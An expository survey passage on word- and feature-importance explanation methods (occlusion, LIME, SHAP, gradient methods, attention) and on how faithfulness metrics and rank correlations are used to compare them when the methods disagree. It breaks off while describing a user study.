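# When explanation methods disagree about the same prediction, and what faithfulness scores can settle

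## How word-importance explanations are made and scored

A feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a number for its importance to that prediction. In a film review, the parts are normally words. If the model classed the review as positive, an attribution might give "superb" 0.60, "film" 0.02 and "slow" −0.20. Sorting the words by their numbers produces a ranking, and most readers look only at the top few words.

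Training a neural network adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, until its outputs fit a set of examples. Anyone with a copy of the network can read these numbers, but nobody can tell from them which words of a review mattered. Researchers devised these methods to find out, and an attribution can sometimes show which words mattered to other kinds of classifier too. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) examined a classifier that sorted messages from internet discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of unseen messages right. For one message, the attribution put weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those came from the atheism group, so the classifier's high accuracy rested partly on an accident of how the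 messages had been collected.

The many attribution methods often rank the words of the same input differently because each defines importance in its own way. Sarpong and Commey (2026) surveyed the field in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and concluded that every such method relies on assumptions, and that an attribution has meaning only relative to them.

### Seven ways of giving a word a number

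In the formulas below, the model score $f(x)$ is the number that the model gives to the output in question for the input $x$, such as the probability of "positive".

Occlusion is the simplest method. Delete one word, run the model again, and take the fall in the model score as the word's importance:

$$a(w) = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } w)$$

If the score is 0.90 with "superb" in the review and 0.40 without it, "superb" gets an importance of 0.50. The result is negative when removing a word raises the score. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, looked for words whose removal helped a sentiment model find the correct label. The top word on their list was "revelatory", from the negative review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams".

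Occlusion removes one word at a time, so it misses the effects of words in combination. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, removes several at once. It draws random subsets of the words in the review, runs the model on each shortened version and records the scores. It then fits a linear formula in which each word present adds a fixed amount to the score, giving the most weight to the versions closest to the full review. The fitted amounts are the attribution, and LIME limits how many words can have a nonzero amount to keep it short enough to read. Ribeiro and colleagues aimed for accuracy only near the original input, and they conceded that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the model is highly nonlinear even there.

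Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on them a family of explanation methods called SHAP. To find a word's Shapley value, start from an empty text, add the words of the review one by one, and note how much the score rises when the word in question arrives. Then average that rise over every possible order of arrival. With $N$ for the set of all $n$ words and $S$ for a set of words already present, the average is

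$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

Suppose a review has two words, "superb" and "moving", and the model's score is 0.50 with neither word, 0.80 with "superb" alone, 0.70 with "moving" alone and 0.90 with both. "Superb" adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. "Moving" adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.10 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.15. The two values add up to 0.40, the full rise in the score.

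Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values have three properties at once. The numbers must add up to the model score, counting the empty input's score as a starting amount. An absent feature must get zero. And if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its number must not fall. But the proof assumes a rule for what the model score is when some words are missing, and Sarpong and Commey stress that different rules give different Shapley values. Computing the values exactly also means scoring every subset of words, and twenty words have more than a million subsets, so practical versions use a sample of them. Kernel SHAP, for example, is LIME's regression with a different weighting, which Lundberg and Lee derived so that the fitted amounts would be Shapley values.

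Gradient methods need access to the inside of the network. The gradient is the rate at which the model's score changes when one input number changes very slightly, and a single backward pass through the network gives this rate for every input number. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used gradients to map which pixels in a photograph bore on a given class. Text needs another step because a language model turns each word into a list of numbers, called its embedding. A word's importance has to combine the rates for the whole list, for instance by taking their overall size.

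Gradient times input multiplies each input's gradient by the input's value. In a linear example from *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017), a model predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, as $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the second investment ranks far higher. But if the person has 1,000 in the first and 10 in the second, gradient times input gives 1,050 and 100, and the order reverses. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient is how much one more unit of money in an investment would add to the prediction, while the product is how much the investment contributes to the predicted total. Ancona and colleagues call attributions "local" if they describe tiny changes around the input, and "global" if they describe a feature's effect compared with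 a baseline, the value that stands in for the feature's absence.

A gradient can also be zero for a feature that plainly matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the curve is flat. The gradient is therefore 0, and so is gradient times input, although the output owes everything to $x$. Their own method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline $x'$, such as a black image or an embedding of zeros, moves in a straight line to the real input, and averages the gradient along the way:

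$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 for half the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the other half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in output. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline, so changing the baseline can change the attributions. The method needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations, while the plain gradient needs one.

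Unlike all of these, attention weights need no separate computation. Many language models contain attention layers, which combine information from several words and give each word a weight as they do so. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) warned in *ERASER* that reading these weights as a ranking of importance does not in general give a faithful explanation, probably because earlier layers have already mixed the words together. The position that began as "film" may by then carry information from "superb", so a weight on it is hard to trace back to either word.

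Researchers' access to a model often determines which of these methods they can use. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) studied ChatGPT, whose parameters are private, in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* They could compute occlusion and LIME, which need only the model's outputs, but not gradient methods, which need its parameters.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

An explanation can look sensible and still be wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for separating plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its prediction. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. If the explanation is plausible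 but unfaithful, the judge has no warning that anything is wrong. The explanation from the classifier of religious messages was the opposite, implausible but faithful. It was useful because "Posting" is an absurd reason for calling a message atheist.

An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, but the highlights would have no connection with how the model reached any of its predictions.

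People also cannot check faithfulness by inspection. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need one. For much the same reason, nobody can write a set of correct explanations to score against. A person can mark the words that make a review positive, but those are the words a person would rely on, and the model may rely on something else. This is most obvious when the model gets the answer wrong, because the explanation must then account for a mistake.

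The correct explanation of a trained model is normally unknown, so a surprising attribution is hard to interpret. If an attribution for a photograph of a butterfly highlights the leaf underneath, the method may have failed, or the network may really rely on leaves to recognise butterflies. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could not think of an experimental test that separated the faults of the attribution method from those of the model and from side effects of altering the input, so they turned to mathematical axioms instead. Researchers can build a rule into a model themselves so that they know what the explanation should contain, but this check isn't available for a model trained in the ordinary way.

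Sarpong and Commey go further, arguing that asking which of two attributions is correct is usually ill-posed, because each is correct under its own assumptions. This is fair for the numbers themselves, as the two investments show. But their argument does not help people who read a ranking as a list of the words the model relied on. That reading is a claim about the model that can be false, so people need a way to test it.

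Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to pass such a test perfectly. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will always disagree with the model on some input, and a single counterexample is therefore a poor reason to discard a method. They argue for measuring faithfulness in degrees, so that researchers could call a method faithful enough for a particular task or kind of input.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

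A faithfulness metric gives an explanation a score without an answer key, usually by changing the input and recording what happens to the model score. Two of the standard ones come from DeYoung and colleagues, who published them with a collection of seven text datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. Let $r$ be the words that the explanation ranks highest. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r)$$

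$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the input without those words and $f(r)$ is the score when the model gets those words and nothing else. Suppose that the full review scores 0.90, that removing the top word brings the score down to 0.40, and that the top word alone scores 0.70. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20.

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because the model's confidence should drop when the words that mattered are removed. Despite the name, it also has low sufficiency, which measures how much confidence drops when the model is given only the top words. A small drop means that those words were nearly enough. Either score can be negative. If the model's confidence had been 0.95 with the top word alone, sufficiency would be −0.05.

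DeYoung and colleagues suggest two ways to choose how many words to remove. One is to remove the average number that people marked in the dataset. The other is to make separate cuts of the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and average the falls in the model's score. If the score falls by 0.05, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.55 at the five cuts, the falls add up to 1.50. The formula divides this by six because it also counts the untouched input, with a fall of zero, so the result is 0.25.

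The researchers tested three explanation methods on a film-review classifier that used BERT, a language model from 2018. For comparison, they also ranked the words at random. The table gives the averaged versions of both metrics and a score for how well each ranking matched the words that people had marked, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Ranking | Match with human marks | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
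|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random order | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention came closest to the human marks. LIME was barely closer to them than chance but scored best on both faithfulness metrics, so on this evidence attention's ranking was more plausible than LIME's but less faithful. The gradient did slightly better than attention on comprehensiveness and slightly worse on sufficiency, so it is less clear which of those two is more faithful.

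The gap between plausibility and faithfulness was wider on a dataset of articles about medical trials. Attention scored 0.506 for its match with the human marks, against 0.014 for a random order, but its comprehensiveness was −0.002, meaning that removing the words it ranked highest barely changed the classifier's prediction. However, the classifier was weak, and DeYoung and colleagues observed that the metrics hardly distinguish between rankings when a model does its task badly.

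Both metrics also rest on assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg note that tests of this type treat each word's contribution as independent of the others, an assumption they do not endorse. Sundararajan and colleagues objected to an earlier version of the test, used on images. They argued that an altered input may be unlike anything in the network's training data, so the score may drop because the input is strange rather than because an important part is missing. With text, the result can depend on what the researcher substitutes for a deleted word. Comprehensiveness also favors occlusion when only one word is removed, because both then compute the same subtraction and no other method can score higher than occlusion.

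### Comparing two rankings

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency score one explanation at a time, so researchers use agreement measures to see how similar two explanations are. The most common measures for complete rankings are the rank correlations Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho. Both range from −1, when one ranking is the reverse of the other, to 1, when the two are identical.

Kendall's tau compares two rankings by checking whether they put each pair of words in the same order. It is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose one explanation ranks five words 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks the same words 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Of the ten pairs, the rankings differ on the top pair and the bottom pair and agree on the other eight, so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

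Spearman's rho uses the distance that each word moves between the two rankings. If $d$ is the difference between a word's two ranks, $n$ is the number of words and there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

In the example, four words move by one place and one stays put, so the squared differences add up to 4 and rho is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

The same two rankings get 0.6 on one measure and 0.8 on the other, so a tau from one study can't be meaningfully compared with a rho from another. Because rho squares the distances, one long move has a large effect. If the top word drops to the bottom and the other four each move up a place, tau is 0.2 and rho is exactly 0. Both measures treat the top and bottom of the list alike. In the first example, swapping the first two words lowers either score as much as swapping the last two. Readers of explanations care mainly about the top words,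 so many studies also count how many of the top few words two explanations share.

Agreement between two explanations can be computed from their two lists alone, without running the model, but testing how faithfully either one describes the model requires experiments on the model. Two methods with the same flaw can agree almost perfectly and both be wrong. When two methods disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong, or whether both are. Faithfulness scores don't always settle this either. When Huang and colleagues compared occlusion, LIME and the explanations that ChatGPT wrote of its own predictions, the three had similar faithfulness scores but ranked the words very differently.

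## Attention weights compared with gradient rankings, 2019 to 2022

Rank correlation became a test of explanations through a dispute about attention. Researchers often coloured the words of a text by their attention weights and presented the picture as the model's reasons. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) asked whether these pictures were faithful. They had no correct explanations to compare them with, so they substituted two rankings, one by gradient and one by occlusion, which they called leave-one-out. They reasoned that if attention weights show which words are responsible for a prediction, the weights should correlate with both rankings.

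### Attention against gradients and leave-one-out

Jain and Wallace's main model was a BiLSTM, which reads a text word by word in both directions and keeps a running summary at each position. It predicts from the sum of these summaries, weighted by attention. They trained it to classify film reviews, news articles, tweets and hospital discharge summaries, to answer questions about a passage, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For every test input, they computed Kendall's tau between the attention ranking and each of the two other rankings.

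The correlations were weak. The average tau between attention and the gradient ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and the predicted class, and the average between attention and leave-one-out ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. On IMDb film reviews, the figures were 0.37 and about 0.30.

Jain and Wallace conceded that irrelevant words might add noise that lowered tau, but they gave two reasons for doubting that noise alone explained the low values. Gradient and leave-one-out rankings correlated with each other more strongly than either did with attention, by an average of 0.2 or more, although noise should have affected them too. And when they replaced the BiLSTM with a much simpler network that processes each word separately, the tau between attention and the gradient rose to between 0.48 and 0.84.

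The result from the simpler network is better evidence because each position in that network holds information about only one word, so a weight on the position is a weight on the word. In a BiLSTM, each position also contains information about neighbouring words, and Jain and Wallace suspected that this mixing caused the low correlations. The agreement between gradients and leave-one-out is weaker evidence, since both measure how the output responds when a word changes and may agree for that reason.

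Jain and Wallace also tested attention without comparing it to another ranking. For one negative review, the largest weight fell on "waste", and the model's score for "positive" was 0.01. They then searched for a very different set of weights that left the score unchanged, and found one that emphasized "was". They argued that it is misleading to show a reader the first set as the reason for the prediction when the second set gives the same prediction. They concluded that standard attention layers do not provide meaningful explanations. They did not regard gradients or leave-one-out as ground truth, and wrote that how strong a correlation "should" be is subjective.

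### "Attention is not not explanation"

In the best-known reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) disputed the substituted weights but accepted the correlation results, which they called "convincing". They objected that Jain and Wallace had altered a trained network's attention weights separately for each review. A real network computes those weights using parameters learned jointly with the rest of the network, and nobody had shown that any trained network would produce the substitutes.

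Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to copy the original's predictions while keeping their attention weights as different as possible. They succeeded, though for most datasets the weights could not move as far as Jain and Wallace's had without changing the predictions. They then fixed the original and the alternative weights inside a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. In recognising diabetes from discharge summaries, the simpler network reached an F1 score (an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.753 with the original weights, 0.503 with the alternative ones and 0.404 with equal weights for all words. On IMDb reviews the scores were 0.905, 0.700 and 0.863. The original weights therefore hold information about which words are useful, although the simpler network's success with them does not prove that the original network's predictions depended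 on those words.

Another of their experiments bears on the correlations, though they did not use it that way. They gave every position in the original BiLSTM equal weight and retrained it. On messages about hockey and baseball, F1 fell only from 0.942 to 0.934, so the model hardly needed attention there. Jain and Wallace had found their lowest tau, 0.08, on this same dataset. Because the model can do without attention on this task, that low correlation is poor evidence about models that need it.

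Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what the explanation is for. It can serve as one plausible account among several, but anyone who needs the single faithful account has reason to be cautious about using it.

Meanwhile, other researchers had begun using correlation to evaluate new methods. In 2020, Mohankumar and colleagues modified a BiLSTM and cited the closer match between its attention weights and integrated gradients as a sign of improvement. Abnar and Zuidema supported a new way of tracing attention through a network by showing that its results correlated with those of a word-removal method.

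### Five attribution methods on two models

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, named this practice "agreement as evaluation" and asked whether the established methods would pass the same test. They compared attention with LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two versions of SHAP. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity on the real input with that on a baseline, and divides the difference among the words. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP estimate Shapley values using integrated gradients and DeepLIFT respectively.

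They applied all of these to a BiLSTM like Jain and Wallace's and to DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT with 67 million parameters. DistilBERT has several layers of attention, so they used attention rollout to combine them into one weight per word. Two of the datasets contain single texts, IMDb reviews and the shorter film-review sentences of SST-2. The other three contain pairs. The task in MNLI and SNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and in Quora it is to decide whether two questions are duplicates. The table gives the average tau over 500 test inputs for some of the comparisons.

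| Model and pair of methods | IMDb | SST-2 | MNLI | SNLI | Quora |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM: attention, integrated gradients | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| BiLSTM: LIME, integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| BiLSTM: DeepLIFT, integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| BiLSTM: Grad-SHAP, Deep-SHAP | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| DistilBERT: attention, integrated gradients | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
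| DistilBERT: LIME, integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| DistilBERT: DeepLIFT, integrated gradients | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| DistilBERT: Grad-SHAP, Deep-SHAP | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

On the BiLSTM, attention does seem to disagree with the other methods more than they disagree with one another, at least for single texts. On DistilBERT, no method agrees much with the others. The tau between DeepLIFT and integrated gradients on the SST-2 sentences is 0.87 with the BiLSTM and 0.05 with DistilBERT. Neely and colleagues calculated that the attribution methods had an average tau of 0.43 with one another on the BiLSTM and 0.11 on DistilBERT. These averages leave out comparisons between a method and its own SHAP version. Attention's average tau with the same methods was 0.18 on the BiLSTM and 0.17 on DistilBERT, so on DistilBERT it agreed with them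 slightly more than they agreed with one another.

*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) is a longer version of the 2021 paper, covering the five attribution methods and two attention-based ones (raw weights for the BiLSTM and rollout for DistilBERT). It repeats the 2021 tau values, so it does not independently confirm them, but it also reports how much tau varied between inputs. For attention and integrated gradients on the BiLSTM's SST-2 sentences, tau averaged 0.11 with a standard deviation of 0.26, so it could easily be negative for a single sentence.

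### What a low correlation can refute

When one explanation method is used as the standard for judging others, the choice of standard can change which one seems better. In Neely's figures for DistilBERT on SST-2, LIME scores 0.29 and attention 0.05 when integrated gradients is the reference. When DeepLIFT is the reference, attention scores 0.13 and LIME 0.06, even though the model, the sentences and the two explanations are the same.

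A low tau does not show which of the two rankings is wrong. To draw a conclusion about attention from it, a researcher must already know that the reference ranking is faithful to the model being studied, and nobody had established that for gradients, leave-one-out or integrated gradients. Favourable results have the same problem, because a closer match with integrated gradients is an improvement in faithfulness only if integrated gradients is faithful. Neely and colleagues accept rank correlation as a measure of quality only where the correct ranking is known.

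They also doubted that a single correct ranking exists. A ranking compresses a complicated computation into a list, and several lists may be equally fair summaries of it. In *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022) argued instead that a trained model can have only one ranking of importance for a given decision, so when methods disagree, at least one must be unfaithful. Their argument works only if the methods measure the same thing, and a gradient and a Shapley value do not. Sarpong and Commey give a procedure for checking this condition. Before calling two methods contradictory, a researcher should check that they explain the same output, treat missing words the same way and use the same baseline, and should then measure how far each method's approximations differ from a more thorough calculation.

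The low agreement between Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP is more troubling than the rest because both are supposed to estimate Shapley values. If they were estimating the same ones, a tau of 0.04 would mean that at least one had the order badly wrong. Neely and colleagues concluded, more cautiously, that users cannot treat the two as interchangeable.

### Words that hardly matter

Some of the disagreement may come from tau itself. In one SST-2 sentence that Neely and colleagues examined, the average tau across the methods was 0.01, even though nearly every method highlighted the word "technically" and a person would have judged the highlights roughly alike.

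Jukić and colleagues made up an example in which two explanations agree on the decisive word but Kendall's tau between their rankings is negative. Two methods explain why a model judged "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great" to be positive. One gives "great" a score of 1.00 and the six other words scores from 0.01 up to 0.06. The other gives "great" 0.80 and the same six words 0.06 down to 0.01. Both attribute the judgment almost entirely to "great". But of the 21 pairs of words, only the 6 that include "great" are in the same order in both rankings. The other 15 are reversed, so tau is (6 − 15)/21 = −0.43. Tau counts a pair of negligible words as heavily as a pair that includes the decisive one, and in a long review most pairs are of negligible words.

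They recommended Pearson's r, which compares the importance numbers themselves and is 0.99 in this example. On real models, r was almost always higher than tau, which they took as a sign that tau had been penalizing trivial differences. That inference is shaky because tau is usually lower than r anyway. For two normally distributed quantities, an r of 0.60 corresponds to a tau of about 0.41. Disagreement also remained under r, which was between 0.20 and 0.27 for integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on DistilBERT on all four of their datasets. Neely and colleagues had also tried Pearson's r and reported results similar to those with tau.

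Jain and Wallace considered counting only the top few words, which would avoid the problem, but they saw no obvious way to choose how many.

The tau values are also less stable than they appear in the tables. Jukić and colleagues used the same two types of network as Neely and colleagues, but different word embeddings for the BiLSTM. On IMDb reviews, they found a tau of 0.28 between DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, where Neely and colleagues had found 0.73.

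### Asking people instead

In 2021 Neely and colleagues recommended running diagnostic tests on each method instead of measuring agreement between methods. In 2022 they suggested that practitioners try several methods and have people judge which explanations fit human intuition for the task, possibly alongside diagnostic tests.

Human judgement of this kind measures plausibility, and Jacovi and Goldberg had advised in 2020 against using it at all to evaluate faithfulness. People judging by intuition would probably have approved of the attention rankings for DeYoung and colleagues' medical-trial articles, even though those rankings scored poorly on comprehensiveness. They would probably also have rejected the explanation that showed the religion classifier relied on "Posting".

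The proposal makes more sense in the 2022 paper's opening example, where a moderator reviews a social-media post that a model removed as misinformation. Highlights that match the moderator's own sense of what is objectionable can save reading time, but they don't show whether the model removed the post because of those words.

### Rank correlation since then

BiLSTMs and DistilBERT are small classifiers by current standards, so their tau values do not predict how closely methods would agree on a current language model. But the objection to using an unverified method as the standard applies to models of any size.

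The dispute about attention was never settled. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, still listed poor correlation with other methods among the arguments against attention, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side. Some later work has avoided the question. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the model's own behaviour as the standard, and learns how much to count each of a language model's many sets of attention weights so that the total predicts the effect of removing part of the input.

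Researchers still compute rank correlations, often for purposes that do not require either ranking to be correct. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) compares a method's ranking for one class with the same method's ranking for another. Raw attention weights score close to 1 because they give nearly the same explanation regardless of class, a defect that can be detected without a reference method. A low score is weaker evidence about a method's quality, since random rankings would also average about zero. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports the correlation between methods and separately tests faithfulness by switching off parts of a small language model's internal activity and measuring the change in its output.

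Agreement can also rise for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026) compares a language model's ranking of clinical measurements with SHAP values from a separate decision-tree model, and treats disagreement as a warning that the language model may be unreliable. When the language model was given worked examples, the two rankings had the same top measurement in 1% of cases. Adding SHAP information to the examples raised this to 82%. Accuracy also rose, from 68% to 75%, but a model that has been shown a ranking can repeat it without using it to reach its answer.

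## Six explanation methods on the same predictions

The studies of attention measured disagreement by correlating whole rankings. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues instead asked people who use explanations at work what they would call a disagreement. They turned the answers into six agreement measures and applied these to the output of six explanation methods. They published a revised version in a journal in 2024.

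### What data scientists call a disagreement

The researchers interviewed 25 data scientists at three American companies in technology and finance. Of these, 22 almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often seen the methods disagree. That share may be lower among data scientists in general, because the researchers recruited through the companies' explainability groups and related mailing lists.

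Most of the interviewees (21) paid closest attention to the top features, usually the first five to ten, and called it a disagreement when two methods named different ones. A different order among the top features counted as a disagreement for 18 interviewees, and a difference in a feature's sign mattered to 19. One interviewee described a loan refusal in which one method showed a past bankruptcy contributing to the refusal and another showed it weighing against refusal. Particular pairs of features mattered to 16, who looked at, for example, whether salary outranked credit score.

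Nearly all of them (24) thought the importance numbers cannot be compared across methods. LIME gives the coefficients of a fitted formula and SHAP gives shares of the model score, so 0.3 from one does not mean the same as 0.3 from the other. This is a good reason not to subtract one method's numbers from the other's. It is a weaker objection to Pearson's r, which Jukić and colleagues recommended, because multiplying all of one method's numbers by ten does not change r.

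### Six measures and one pair of rankings

Four of the six measures look only at the top $k$ features of each explanation. Krishna and colleagues choose these by the size of the importance number and ignore its sign, so a feature that counts strongly against the prediction can be among them. If $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the two sets of top features, then

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|T_A \cap T_B|}{k}$$

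Rank agreement has the same denominator, but it counts a shared feature only if both rankings put it in the same position. Sign agreement requires the same sign instead of the same position, and signed rank agreement requires both. The other two measures use every feature, or whichever features the user cares about. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order, and rank correlation is Spearman's rho between the two rankings.

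Suppose one method ranks five features a, b, c, d, e and another ranks them b, c, a, e, d. Feature a counts towards the prediction in the first explanation and against it in the second, while each of the other features has the same sign in both. With $k = 3$, the scores are as follows.

| Measure | What counts as agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | a feature is in both top threes | 1.00 |
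| Rank agreement | it also has the same position | 0.00 |
| Sign agreement | it is in both top threes with the same sign | 0.67 |
| Signed rank agreement | it also has the same position | 0.00 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | a pair of features is in the same order | 0.70 |
| Rank correlation | features have similar ranks overall | 0.60 |

Both top threes contain a, b and c, so feature agreement is perfect. None of the three holds the same position in both, so rank agreement is zero. Of the ten pairs, seven are in the same order and three (a and b, a and c, d and e) are reversed, so Kendall's tau is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. The squared changes in rank add up to 8, so Spearman's rho is 1 − (6 × 8)/120 = 0.6.

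Rank agreement is strict because moving one feature can change the ranks of all the others, and a feature that is off by even one place gets no credit. Here a has dropped two places, which moves b and c up by one each. Krishna and colleagues also tried a softer version that subtracts a penalty for each place moved, and it gives these two rankings 0.56. Another of their variants computes rho using only features that are in at least one of the top threes. It gives −0.5 because it leaves out d and e, and most of the feature pairs that both rankings put in the same order include d or e.

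The same two rankings can therefore score anything from −0.5 to 1. Saying that two methods "agree 70%" means little without naming the measure and the value of $k$. It also helps to compare the score with the average for two random rankings of $n$ features, which is $k/n$ for feature agreement, $1/n$ for rank agreement, 0.5 for pairwise rank agreement and 0 for rank correlation.

### Court records, news articles and photographs

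Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, which make 15 pairs: LIME, Kernel SHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many slightly altered copies of the input. For the methods that rely on sampling, they raised the number of samples until the explanations hardly changed or used far more samples than earlier work recommended, so sampling error probably explains little of the disagreement. They called a disagreement non-trivial if rank correlation was below 0.50 or any of the other five measures was below 0.75.

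Their first dataset holds the records of 4,937 defendants. American judges have used a commercial program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The researchers trained a neural network on seven features, including age, race and number of earlier offences, to predict whether COMPAS would rate a defendant as high or low risk. With $k = 5$, the methods scored somewhat higher on feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement than on the other measures.

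Random rankings would show the same pattern. Any two sets of five features out of seven must share at least three, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.60, and random rankings would average 0.71. They would average 0.50 on pairwise rank agreement but only 0.14 on rank agreement. A feature agreement of 0.70 would therefore be no better than chance, even though it would look fairly high on a scale from 0 to 1.

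Rank agreement on COMPAS fell as $k$ increased. It would stay level for random rankings, so the fall means the methods matched more often in the first positions than in the later ones. This is mildly reassuring for people who read only the top-ranked features.

For 14 of the 15 pairs of methods, rank correlation was negative for multiple defendants among the more than a thousand tested. A pair can have such cases even when its average correlation is well above zero.

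The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs agreed little. This division matches the one between local and global attributions in the example of the two investments. Sarpong and Commey similarly note that the gradient and Kernel SHAP compute such different quantities that it would be strange if they agreed.

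Krishna and colleagues suspected that complicated models and large numbers of features both make disagreement worse. Disagreement was similar or stronger for the neural network than for logistic regression, a simpler model that adds up weighted features. On a dataset of German loan applications with 20 features, some agreement scores were lower than on COMPAS. But the results did not change drastically overall when they added datasets with up to 128 features, although LIME and Kernel SHAP correlated much less with the other methods on the largest. The number of features therefore explains at most part of the disagreement.

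For text, the researchers trained an LSTM, the one-directional form of the BiLSTM in the attention studies, to sort news items into four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology. The model classified 91% of unseen items correctly. They set $k$ to 11, about a quarter of the average length of 44 words. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Random rankings of 44 words would score about 0.02, so most pairs were not far above chance at putting the same word in the same position.

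Some of the methods have more in common when measured by feature agreement. The gradient and gradient times input shared 61% of their top 11 words, compared with about 25% expected by chance. These two were among the pairs that disagreed most on COMPAS, so a pair's agreement on one kind of data is a poor guide to its agreement on another. LIME's average rank correlation with the other methods was 0.273, and Kernel SHAP's was 0.113. LIME is therefore more typical of the six methods than Kernel SHAP, but not necessarily more faithful.

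The largest contrast came from photographs classified by ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 and a feature agreement of 0.95, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001. But LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked regions of the photograph, such as a whole object, and the gradient methods ranked single pixels. Two methods can agree that a dog mattered more than the grass around it and still rank thousands of neighbouring pixels differently. Both the methods and the unit of explanation differed between the two pairs, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from each.

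### How people chose between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues then showed five pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network's predictions to 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from companies. Twelve of the 25 had also taken part in the interviews. Participants said how much the two explanations in each pair agreed and, unless they saw complete agreement, which one they would rely on.

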